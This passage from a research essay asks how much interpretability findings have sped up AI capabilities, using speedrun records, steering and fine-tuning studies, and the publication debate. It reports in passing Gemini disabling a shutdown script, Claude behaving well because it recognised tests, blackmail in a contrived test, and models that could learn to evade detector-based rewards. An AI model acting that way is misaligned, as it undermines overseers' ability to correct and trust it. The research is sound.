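The fifth change, document alignment, saved 3 seconds by starting each training sequence at the beginning of a document. One reason for the change was to keep the document's first token available to attention, for which Dial cites the StreamingLLM paper on attention sinks. His other two reasons are unrelated to model internals. Each training step includes more varied text, and no training is wasted on passages that start mid-document.

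| Changes counted as drawing on internals | Seconds saved | Share of 28 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Smear module and attention gate | 2 | 7% |
| The same, plus the removed layer | 3.5 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus attention windows and document alignment | 10.5 | 38% |

Dial did not group the changes this way, and someone else could group them differently. For instance, the test that identified the dispensable layer required no understanding of what the layer did. The definition affects the result far more than uncertainty about any particular saving. The 38% was also calculated by giving internal findings full credit for changes made for several reasons. Crediting them with only one of the three reasons for document alignment would reduce the share to 30%.

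Dial's estimates may also overstate how much the changes based on internals contributed. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the official time of every record since January 2025. The time fell by 1.1 seconds with the smear module and 0.3 seconds with the attention gate. It fell by 32.3 seconds over the period Dial covers, so these two records account for about 4% of the reduction. Including the layer removal brings the share to 7%.

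Interpretability could hardly have helped find some of the other improvements. Nine of Dial's 28 seconds came from engineering, such as loading data in advance and arranging numbers so the chips could exchange them faster. Some of the other 19 came from better optimisation and lower-precision arithmetic.

### A record based on induction

The speedrun's clearest use of an interpretability finding came in December 2025, in *New WR 128.8s* (ClassicLarry, 2025). Dial, who submits code as ClassicLarry, replaced half of the numbers in each key with the corresponding numbers from the previous token's key, a change called partial key offset. A comment in the code gives the reason: "Enables 1-layer induction." As with Baichuan's KV shifting, a head can then find a token by the token before it, without relying on an earlier layer.

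Baichuan's method blends the two keys, while Dial's leaves half of the current key intact. A query can use the shifted half to find what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, or the unshifted half for anything else, such as finding a verb. Dial applied the offset only in layers with long windows, which he thought were mainly responsible for induction. Applying it in every layer gave the lowest loss but took more time than it saved.

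The change let Dial train for 50 fewer steps, each of which took 60 milliseconds. He reported a gain of about 2.4 seconds, which included the effect of four smaller updates. Brunborg's list shows a gain of only 1.4 seconds, because the previous record ran a second slower when Dial timed it again on his own machine. Differences between machines can therefore be nearly as large as the gains from a successful idea.

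Partial key offset meets the insight-first standard, but the design was not new. After building it, Dial searched the literature and found Baichuan's paper on KV shifting, which had "similar intuitions". Another contributor then pointed to code by Bo Peng, the creator of RWKV, that also shifted half of the dimensions. The contributor dated the code to 2020, before anyone had described induction heads. So the finding led Dial to a design that others had already reached, some of them without the finding.

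The explanation may also have limited what Dial tried. When someone suggested shifting the values as well, he replied that he wasn't sure how that would help. Induction doesn't require shifting the values, but Baichuan had found in tests that it helped.

### Studies that did not produce a record

Dial has also examined models without an immediate plan to speed them up. In forum comments, he describes studying why training kept increasing one huge activation in GPT-2, which reaches about 3,000 in dimension 447 at the first token. When he scaled it up by hand, attention to the first token rose at every layer, head and position. He concluded that later tokens were all driving the value up because their surplus attention had to go somewhere.

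He then asked why language models have no parameters set aside for this purpose. His speedrun gate addresses the same problem, but the comments don't link it to the study, so they aren't evidence that the study led to it.

In *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2-scale transformers*, Dial found that one of the speedrun model's 768 dimensions had come to represent uncertainty. When a vector lies entirely along that dimension, the model predicts each token roughly according to how common it is in ordinary text. Neurons can therefore lower or raise the model's confidence by pushing that dimension one way or the other.

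Dial traced this to the random starting vector for "the", which happened to have an unusually large negative value in that dimension. Training amplified the difference because "the" is so common. He started the study because his charts looked "incredibly weird", and he reports no gain in speed. He asks whether engineers could choose starting values that make a model easier to interpret. A list of records leaves out work like this, so it can't show how often looking inside a model leads to an improvement.

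### The records up to October 2026

METR's classification stops at the 1.43-minute record (about 86 seconds). By October 2026 contributors had reduced the time to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the original run. METR's shares are now out of date, since adding Brunborg's record alone and classing it as an invention would raise the share of invented ideas from 14% to about 43%.

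Brunborg's method has little to do with model internals. Language models learn poorly from text they have seen only a few times, which includes many quotations, facts and stock phrases. While the main chips train the model, otherwise idle processors build a table of which tokens followed each short sequence in a 37-billion-token collection. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, this lowered the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19.

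He started from a fact about text, spare hardware, and studies of how well models remember rare material. Those studies are about the models' behaviour, so they count as interpretability only under the broad definition.

Brunborg's list makes it possible to repeat the share calculation for the whole period since January 2025, when the record stood at 214.2 seconds. The shares below use logarithms, and each row includes the ones above it:

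| Records counted | Share of the speed-up to 39.9 seconds | Share of the speed-up to 6.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Smear module, attention gate, partial key offset | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Plus the removed layer and exclusive self-attention | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Plus two designs whose source papers cite findings about internals | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Plus the five 2025 records that changed attention windows or document alignment | 13.0% | 6.3% |

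This grouping is again a matter of judgement. Exclusive self-attention, a 2026 change, removes information that the residual stream already contains. The first design in the third row is a table of vectors for pairs of tokens. According to METR, it combines a 2017 technique with ideas from DeepSeek's Engram. It cut the time by 5.3%, several times the combined reduction from the smear module and attention gate.

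The second comes from the Chinese company Caiyun. TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录，相关代码已并入官方开源仓库* reports that the company's team set two records for model training speed in 2026 with architectures it had already published. One of these architectures lets attention heads combine their results. The 2024 paper that introduced it lists redundant heads, which Voita's and Michel's groups had described in 2019, as one of the problems it addresses.

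The last row is an overestimate, because those five records also included unrelated changes such as faster attention software. But Brunborg's list describes each record in one line, so it may omit other links to interpretability. Even so, a few missed cases of similar size would still leave the first row small. Findings about internals produced several records, but none of the biggest gains came directly from such a finding.

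### How contributors look for ideas

For a July 2026 study, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six of those records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One estimated that finding the first sign of a record took around 20 hours of tinkering. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick.

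Outside research had clearly inspired three of the six records. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. If ideas are scarce, a finding that suggests something new to try could be useful even if it explains the result badly. But the contributors didn't single out interpretability as a source of ideas.

Dial recommends trying many ideas quickly, because people learn most from working out why an idea failed. He also recommends working "backwards from the data" instead of going from one paper to the next, since everyone else has read the same papers. Examining how a model predicts one odd web address is an example of working backwards from the data. So interpretability may be more useful to him as a habit of looking closely at a model than as a body of published findings.

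The blogger djdumpling and two classmates at Yale, who set a record in May 2026, reported that they took ideas from recent papers, conversations with language models and the rankings of another contest. They worked on a couple of dozen variants, and about a third of their ideas failed in the first run. Adding an explicit attention sink had no effect because the first token of each document already served as one. Register tokens, borrowed from image models, also failed.

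The idea that worked was exclusive self-attention, from a paper by a researcher named Zhai. The output of an attention head partly repeats the current token's own value vector, which adds nothing useful because the residual stream already contains that information. If y is the head's output and v̂ is the value vector scaled to length 1, the method removes the repeated part:

y′ = y − a(y·v̂)v̂.

With *a* fixed at 1, as in the paper, the model narrowly missed the target loss. The students then had the model learn a separate *a* for each head and looked at the learned values. In one layer the values were close to 1, while in another some were below 0.2. Since the deepest layers didn't seem to benefit most, the students extended the method from three layers to six. This let them cut 30 of 1,440 training steps and save a little over half a second.

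The same numbers also led the students to guess wrongly that the layer with the smallest values hardly needed the correction. Removing the correction from that layer brought no improvement. Both ideas they drew from the internal measurements were reasonable, and they needed training comparisons to find out which was right.

AI agents now try more variants than any person could. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents making about 10,000 runs over two weeks in a version of the contest restricted mainly to the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. They reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated system reduced the main record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. In a related contest, the system's best solutions combined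 many changes and "were not driven by one trick".

Dial's induction idea removed steps that made up about 2.3% of the run, roughly the same gain as Prime Intellect's 10,000 attempts. The comparison is loose because the two contests had different rules and different amounts of earlier tuning, but it suggests that a good reason to try something can replace a lot of searching. Searching is getting easier, though, so the same insight will save less time if agents would have tried the change anyway. METR's agents did not yet search that widely. One produced about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

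### Accounts from larger training runs

Engineers who train larger models can't test ideas in two minutes, but their published accounts describe a similar process. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face engineers built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. They started from a proven design, considered changes that other teams had reported, and adopted a change only after testing it in smaller runs. The tests and debugging together used more than half as much computing as the final training run.

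Hugging Face's engineers removed rotary position encoding from every fourth layer of SmolLM3. Researchers at Cohere, another AI company, had proposed a similar arrangement after comparing attention patterns in models with and without position encoding. The Hugging Face engineers wanted better performance on long texts, and their tests showed no loss on short ones. Analysis of model internals thus contributed to SmolLM3, but through a finished design that the engineers could test without relying on the analysis.

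Engineers at the leading closed laboratories rarely describe their work in such detail. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, described a cycle of having ideas, testing them at increasing scales and working out what went wrong. He said working out what went wrong takes more effort than most people would expect. He also said researchers had long lists of ideas, and many that should have worked did not. The speedrun contributor complained instead of a shortage of ideas, and the difference may be because large experiments cost much more.

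If choosing among ideas and diagnosing failures are the main difficulties, interpretability could help large laboratories in ways the speedrun doesn't record. For example, an engineer might look at activations to decide whether to fix an idea or drop it. But engineers can diagnose failures from loss curves and simpler measurements too, and Douglas's general description doesn't show how often they need more than that.

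### How well the speedrun represents model engineering

Some speedrun methods carry over to larger models. In an early test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a version of the speedrun recipe matched GPT-2's largest model on one benchmark at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's earlier attempt. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many improvements in nanochat, his project for training small chatbots, came from the speedrun. nanochat accepts a change only if it works for models of different depths, so these improvements aren't specific to one model size.

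The speedrun's best-known contribution to large models is Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others now use. Its designers developed it from mathematical work on optimisation and experiments in an earlier contest with small images, not from a finding about the inside of a trained network. Dial's three changes have not had a similar influence. Larger models do use gates and shifted keys, but other teams had introduced them first.

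Keller Jordan, the project's founder, concedes that some other methods probably won't work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found no speedrun method whose benefit clearly grows with model size, and warns that some may be hacks that work only at one scale. The contest also measures only training time, whereas many of the changes in DeepSeek's and Google's models reduce the cost of running them. It involves little compression, where engineers have used findings about outlier features most directly.

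The choice of contributors may make interpretability look more important than it is. Dial submitted the smear module, the attention gate and the partial key offset, so the first row of the long-run calculation is one person's work. He enjoys studying model internals and says he explores capabilities because the quick feedback helps him understand how AI systems behave. He did not work in AI when he made the 2025 changes, and he expected the large labs to be far ahead. According to METR, ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up, so the interests of one or two people can noticeably change which ideas get tried.

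Like the technical reports, the list of records omits most failures, which may make interpretability look more useful than it is. But if contributors rarely tried ideas from interpretability, its small share of the gains is weak evidence of how useful the findings might be. Dial's and djdumpling's accounts include both successes and failures, but calculating a success rate would require counting all the attempts by source, which nobody has done.

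## Interpretability methods tested in training and post-training

In the cases described so far, a finding about model internals suggested a design, and engineers then trained the model in the usual way. Researchers have also tried using interpretability tools directly to train or adjust models. Most of this work concerns post-training, when developers teach a model that has learned to predict text to follow instructions and behave well. In the most careful comparisons, the tools have usually performed worse than prompting, fine-tuning or simple classifiers. Most of the successes make models safer or more reliable rather than more capable. Laboratories mainly report using such tools to audit and monitor models, not to improve them.

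### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αw,

where w is a direction that represents some concept and α sets the strength. Sparse autoencoders can supply thousands of such directions. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then labels each feature by reading passages that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic turned up one such feature in a version of Claude, which began bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation.

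Demonstrations like this don't show whether steering works better than asking the model to talk about bridges. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with ordinary methods. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept.

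A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. A second test measured how well the methods detected which passages contained a concept. Its score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

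| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
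| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Sparse autoencoders did badly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection. Using the training examples to choose features fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept won't necessarily steer the model towards it.

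Prompting has an advantage because developers have already trained these models to follow instructions. A prompted model can mention the concept where it fits, whereas steering pushes in the same direction at every token. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following the instruction. Prompting also improved more with model size, with its score rising from about 0.71 in the small model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the sparse autoencoders barely improved.

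Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were partly to blame, because automatic labelling tends to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the site's forums but still trailed prompting.

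This only partly supports sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen tested features selected for good matches, while AxBench had sampled concepts from the existing list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it on those labels. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

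Sparse autoencoders also compete with methods that find directions using less compute. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons, which require no extra training, steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

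These experiments tested ways to control what a model writes, which matters for both products and safety. None was designed to make a model more capable.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published a test of them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, did better and needed little compute. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

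*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by another group that included some of the same researchers, reported a similar result. Sparse autoencoders initially looked promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simple methods could do about as well.

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind wrote that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had been disappointed by progress, including their own, towards fully reverse-engineering models. They now recommend choosing a task that gives measurable feedback and trying the simplest methods first. For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied, so they did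 not need to examine its activations.

Nanda and colleagues say they had measured progress by how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilt activations with few active features, and learned little from this about what the tool was good for. They still consider it powerful for discovering things nobody knew to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows about a person, but think researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

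The team's aim is safety, so it was not judging whether sparse autoencoders could improve capabilities when it made its decision. But its members work at a company that trains leading models and had good reason to look for practical uses. If the features had given the company's engineers an easy way to improve those models, the team would probably have had more reason to continue.

### Fine-tuning a model's representations

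Representation fine-tuning is the best-documented attempt to use interpretability to improve ordinary performance. Orgad and colleagues cite it as a tested method inspired by interpretability findings. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others at Stanford published it in 2024. It grew out of experiments in which researchers swapped part of a model's activations between two inputs to find which part carried a concept. If changing a small part of the activations can change behaviour in a controlled way, training might need to adjust only that part.

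The main version, LoReFT, leaves the model's weights alone and learns the edit

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R specifies a few directions in the activations. The edit replaces the components of the vector h along those directions, Rh, with Wh + b. Training adjusts R, W and b.

On common-sense reasoning tests, LoReFT raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, while training about one twenty-seventh as many parameters. On arithmetic tests, LoReFT scored 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. The team took the LoRA scores from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't show what LoRA could have achieved with equally careful tuning.

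LoReFT grew out of interpretability research, but its aim was capability and efficiency, and engineers can use it without understanding what the chosen directions mean. LoRA remains the usual choice, partly because engineers can merge its changes into the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. No leading model seems to have shipped with LoReFT, although a company could use it without saying so.

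### Selecting training data

Influence methods estimate how much each training example helps or hurts a model. The simplest version follows from how training works. A step on example z moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient of the loss, L, on that example. The loss on a target task t then changes by about

−η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z should help with t. Classical influence functions add a correction that approximates retraining the model from scratch, but this correction requires a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters.

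Orgad and colleagues count methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data as interpretability, and say their uses include finding mislabelled examples. In a 2025 robotics study, researchers used influence functions, one of these methods, to identify harmful demonstrations, and a robot trained on 33% of the original data achieved state-of-the-art results. These methods don't show how a model represents anything, so they fit the broad definition of interpretability much better than the one used here.

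In 2024, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues at Princeton introduced LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting instruction data to improve a language model's capability on chosen tasks. They reported that training on the selected 5% often worked better than training on all the data.

A larger comparison by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in 2025 was less favourable. When selecting from pools of up to 5.8 million examples, many recent methods did worse than random selection while using more computing. The most consistent method averaged a model's internal vectors for each example and picked the examples closest to the target task. Information from inside the model helped to choose data, but only as a measure of similarity, which didn't require anyone to interpret it.

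Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. Removing answers that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers stopped a model from confusing dates or resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, while dropping the same prompts did not. The traits apparently passed through answers that didn't obviously display them. Methods that look inside models could help here, since reading the data isn't enough, but the fix that worked was changing the teacher.

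### Training against unwanted traits

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in work with Anthropic in 2025, address this kind of problem. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and also prompted it to avoid that trait. They calculated the trait's vector by subtracting the model's average activations when avoiding the trait from its average activations when showing it. They tested three main traits (malice, flattery and making things up) in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

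The team used the vectors in two ways that affect training. One was to screen data by measuring how much further the training answers lay along a vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. This difference predicted which datasets would strengthen the trait, and it helped identify some examples that a language model filter had missed.

In the other use, the team added the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning did less to build it into the weights. When the team removed the vector afterwards, the model showed less of the trait than one fine-tuned normally. This method also preserved general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, better than steering against the trait after fine-tuning.

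Persona vectors were intended to improve safety and reliability, and were compared mainly with ordinary fine-tuning and with steering applied after training. A simpler alternative, inoculation prompting, appeared within months. It adds an instruction to show the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. This relies on the same logic but doesn't require access to activations. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had started using inoculation prompting to train Claude, but it has made no comparable public statement about persona vectors. As with steering, a prompt-based method may have provided much of the practical benefit.

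Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method that Nanda and colleagues use as a worked example, depends more on interpretation, because researchers have to judge what directions in a model's activations mean before choosing which to block. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Helena Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions related to this behaviour, partly with sparse autoencoders, and blocked them during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer, and the models still learned the coding task. This safety result is one of the better arguments for sparse autoencoders as training tools, though the experiments were designed to produce the problem.

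In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained probes on the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B to identify claims that the model had probably made up. It then used the probes' outputs as rewards in reinforcement learning, to teach the model to correct or withdraw such claims. The resulting model was 58% less likely to make things up than the original, and its scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

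The aim was reliability, and the result is promising, but the 58% figure compares an untreated model with the complete system, in which the probes also run alongside the finished model. The more demanding comparison is with reinforcement learning that uses an ordinary language model as the judge, at the same total cost. Probes cost much less to run than a large judge that searches the web, so they could do better in that comparison even if they were somewhat less accurate.

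Some safety researchers object to rewards of this kind because a model punished whenever a detector fires may learn to avoid the detector and keep the behaviour. Developers would then lose a tool they need for audits. Goodfire's team tried to reduce this risk by reading the signals from a frozen copy of the original model. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered for one task but together steered for an unrelated one. He built these vectors to do this, so naturally occurring directions may behave more predictably. Still, a direction that seems to represent honesty in one test may do something else when training pushes on it harder.

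### What laboratories say they use

The best-known example from a leading model is an audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not outperform this simple steering vector. Anthropic used the intervention to assess the model more accurately, not to improve its behaviour.

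Anthropic used a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions helped diagnose safety problems and revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

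Companies also use internal signals to monitor deployed models. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its research had informed probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The Japanese company Rakuten has used classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information in messages to its AI assistant, which shows that sparse autoencoders have some practical use outside research. However, this kind of monitoring doesn't change the underlying model.

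Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

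Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment. He says alignment training often generalises poorly, with attempts to shape Claude's character changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If engineers could tell early on from internal measurements whether training will generalise, they could choose between training methods sooner. This is a research goal, and he does not report any improvement from it yet.

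An audit can also improve a model indirectly, if engineers learn why something went wrong and change the training data. This may well happen inside companies, but no 2026 system card (the safety report released with a model) seems to describe a specific training change prompted by an interpretability finding and report its measured effect.

Convincing evidence of uptake would be a model released by a company in which an interpretability method outperformed a well-tuned ordinary method at equal total cost. That cost should include labelling examples, training any sparse autoencoder and running extra components. Orgad and colleagues also ask that gains hold across settings and random seeds without harming other abilities. A developer could meet this standard by training two copies of a model, one with feature-based rewards and one with rewards from the best judge available on the same budget,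 and releasing the better copy along with the results.

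## What the record implies for estimates of capability spillover

Capability spillover is the amount by which research done for understanding or safety speeds up AI capability progress. The public record suggests that interpretability findings have contributed little, probably less than two weeks' worth of progress in training efficiency per year. That estimate covers ordinary findings. The record can't rule out a single rare insight that could bring years of progress, and much of the dispute over publishing interpretability research is about that possibility.

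### The dispute over publication

In April 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research, given that it might help capabilities more than safety. They found no general answer and recommended deciding case by case. Publishing attracts researchers to the field and gets them feedback, but it is irreversible, and most people who read a widely shared machine learning paper care more about capabilities than safety. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, and further examples of a known mechanism almost harmless.

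They also distinguished several ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. It could directly produce a better model, give engineers a reason to try something, or speed up testing and debugging. They knew of no case where it had directly produced a better model. They knew of two papers where it had given engineers a reason to try something, apparently those on H3 and Hyena, whose authors had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation.

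Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, had taken a more cautious position shortly before. He supported interpretability research but thought researchers should stop sharing it openly once it could significantly advance the strongest models. He guessed that they were not yet close to such insights, but that they would find serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make them safe. He wanted a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

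Under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter argued that publishing is clearly good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. The commenter said that overriding this would take a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, which "isn't borne out empirically". Another commenter answered that interpretability hadn't helped capabilities because it was not good yet, and that researchers who could read a network well enough to rewrite its algorithm by hand would also know how to build a better one. This commenter saw understanding, alignment and capability as "all one tech tree", much as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

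Neel Nanda, who later led the Google DeepMind team that moved away from sparse autoencoders, wanted interpretability to be a large and open field. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities work, but that trying to track indirect effects would paralyse them. He wrote that a project that would do harm once published was probably the wrong one to start. He also worried about the field's culture, and said he would be sad if the work it most admired was the work that made models better.

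Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at Anthropic, described a procedure similar to the one Hobbhahn and Chan recommended. Anthropic treated no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and formally reviewed difficult cases. Olah declined to say what the company considered safe, because he thought even discussing that would be irresponsible.

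By 2025 and 2026, leading researchers, including Nanda's team and Orgad and colleagues, were writing more about whether interpretability was useful enough than about whether it might advance AI capabilities too much.

Almost everyone in the 2023 dispute agreed that spillover had been small so far. The optimists expect a small effect, but the "tech tree" commenter also predicted one for as long as interpretability remained weak. The record therefore can't show which of them is right about a much more successful field, though it can help estimate how large the effect has been.

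### What a 5% gain is worth

Suppose an interpretability finding leads to a change that makes training 5% more efficient, so a given amount of computing does the work of 5% more. If efficiency would have grown r-fold per year anyway, the change is worth

days of progress = 365 × ln(1.05) / ln(r).

Estimates of r vary. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated in 2024 that efficiency grew 2.83-fold per year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for growth of about 2.1-fold per year over the same period. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach separately compared recent speedrun models with the original 2019 GPT-2 and estimated growth of roughly 1.65-fold per year.

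| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Value of a 5% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65× | Speedrun models compared with GPT-2 | 36 days |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 24 days |
| 2.83× | Ho and colleagues | 17 days |
| 3× | Round figure | 16 days |

A given improvement equals fewer days of progress when everything else is improving quickly. It equals fewer still when measured against overall AI progress, because developers also spend more on computing each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold annually. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined growth is 12.3-fold, and a 5% gain equals only seven days of progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a larger share of AI progress to algorithms, perhaps 60 to 80%, which would make the gain equal to 10 to 13 days.

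The 16-day estimate also assumes that the finding caused the change, that every developer adopted it, and that nobody would have made the change otherwise. If there is a 50% chance that engineers would have made the change at the same time without the finding, and the developers who adopt it account for half of frontier progress, the expected value falls to four days.

Rediscovery then limits how long even those four days last. If another team would have found the change a year later, models trained during that year are slightly ahead of where they would have been, but models trained afterwards are not ahead at all. Nobody knows the waiting time in advance. A simple assumption is that rediscovery is equally likely in every month until it happens, in which case the chance that nobody has found the change after t years is e^(−t/w), where w is the average wait. Starting from the full 16 days,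 the expected lead shrinks like this:

| Average wait for rediscovery | Lead at first | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16 days | 2 days | Less than an hour or two |
| One year | 16 days | 6 days | 19 hours |
| Three years | 16 days | 12 days | 6 days |

The histories of token mixing, registers and sink tokens suggest waits of months, or a year or two at most, so the first two rows are probably closest to the known cases. In the example that assumes a 50% chance and half of developers, a one-year wait would leave a lead of about a day and a half after a year.

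*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep an algorithmic improvement from spreading to the rest of the industry. If an interpretability team works inside such a company, the company's engineers can use the team's findings whether or not they are published, so withholding a paper prevents only the spillover to competitors. In the 2023 discussion, people disagreed about how much the interpretability team was helping Anthropic's engineers. One commenter guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce useful insights for the rest of the company, while another thought it probably chose its research almost independently.

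### How much room history leaves

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Interpretability cannot have contributed more than this total, which Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide among particular changes.

In one study, researchers trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, with and without widely adopted components, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components individually improved efficiency by less than 1.5 times. Multiplying the separate improvements predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but because they overlapped, the components together gave only 7.9 times. Several changes inspired by interpretability also address the same problem as one another. A model with a learned sink has less to gain from an attention gate, so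 adding up their separate benefits would overstate the total.

Some gains grew with scale. The older design in their comparison was the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before 2017. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023 gave these results:

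| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

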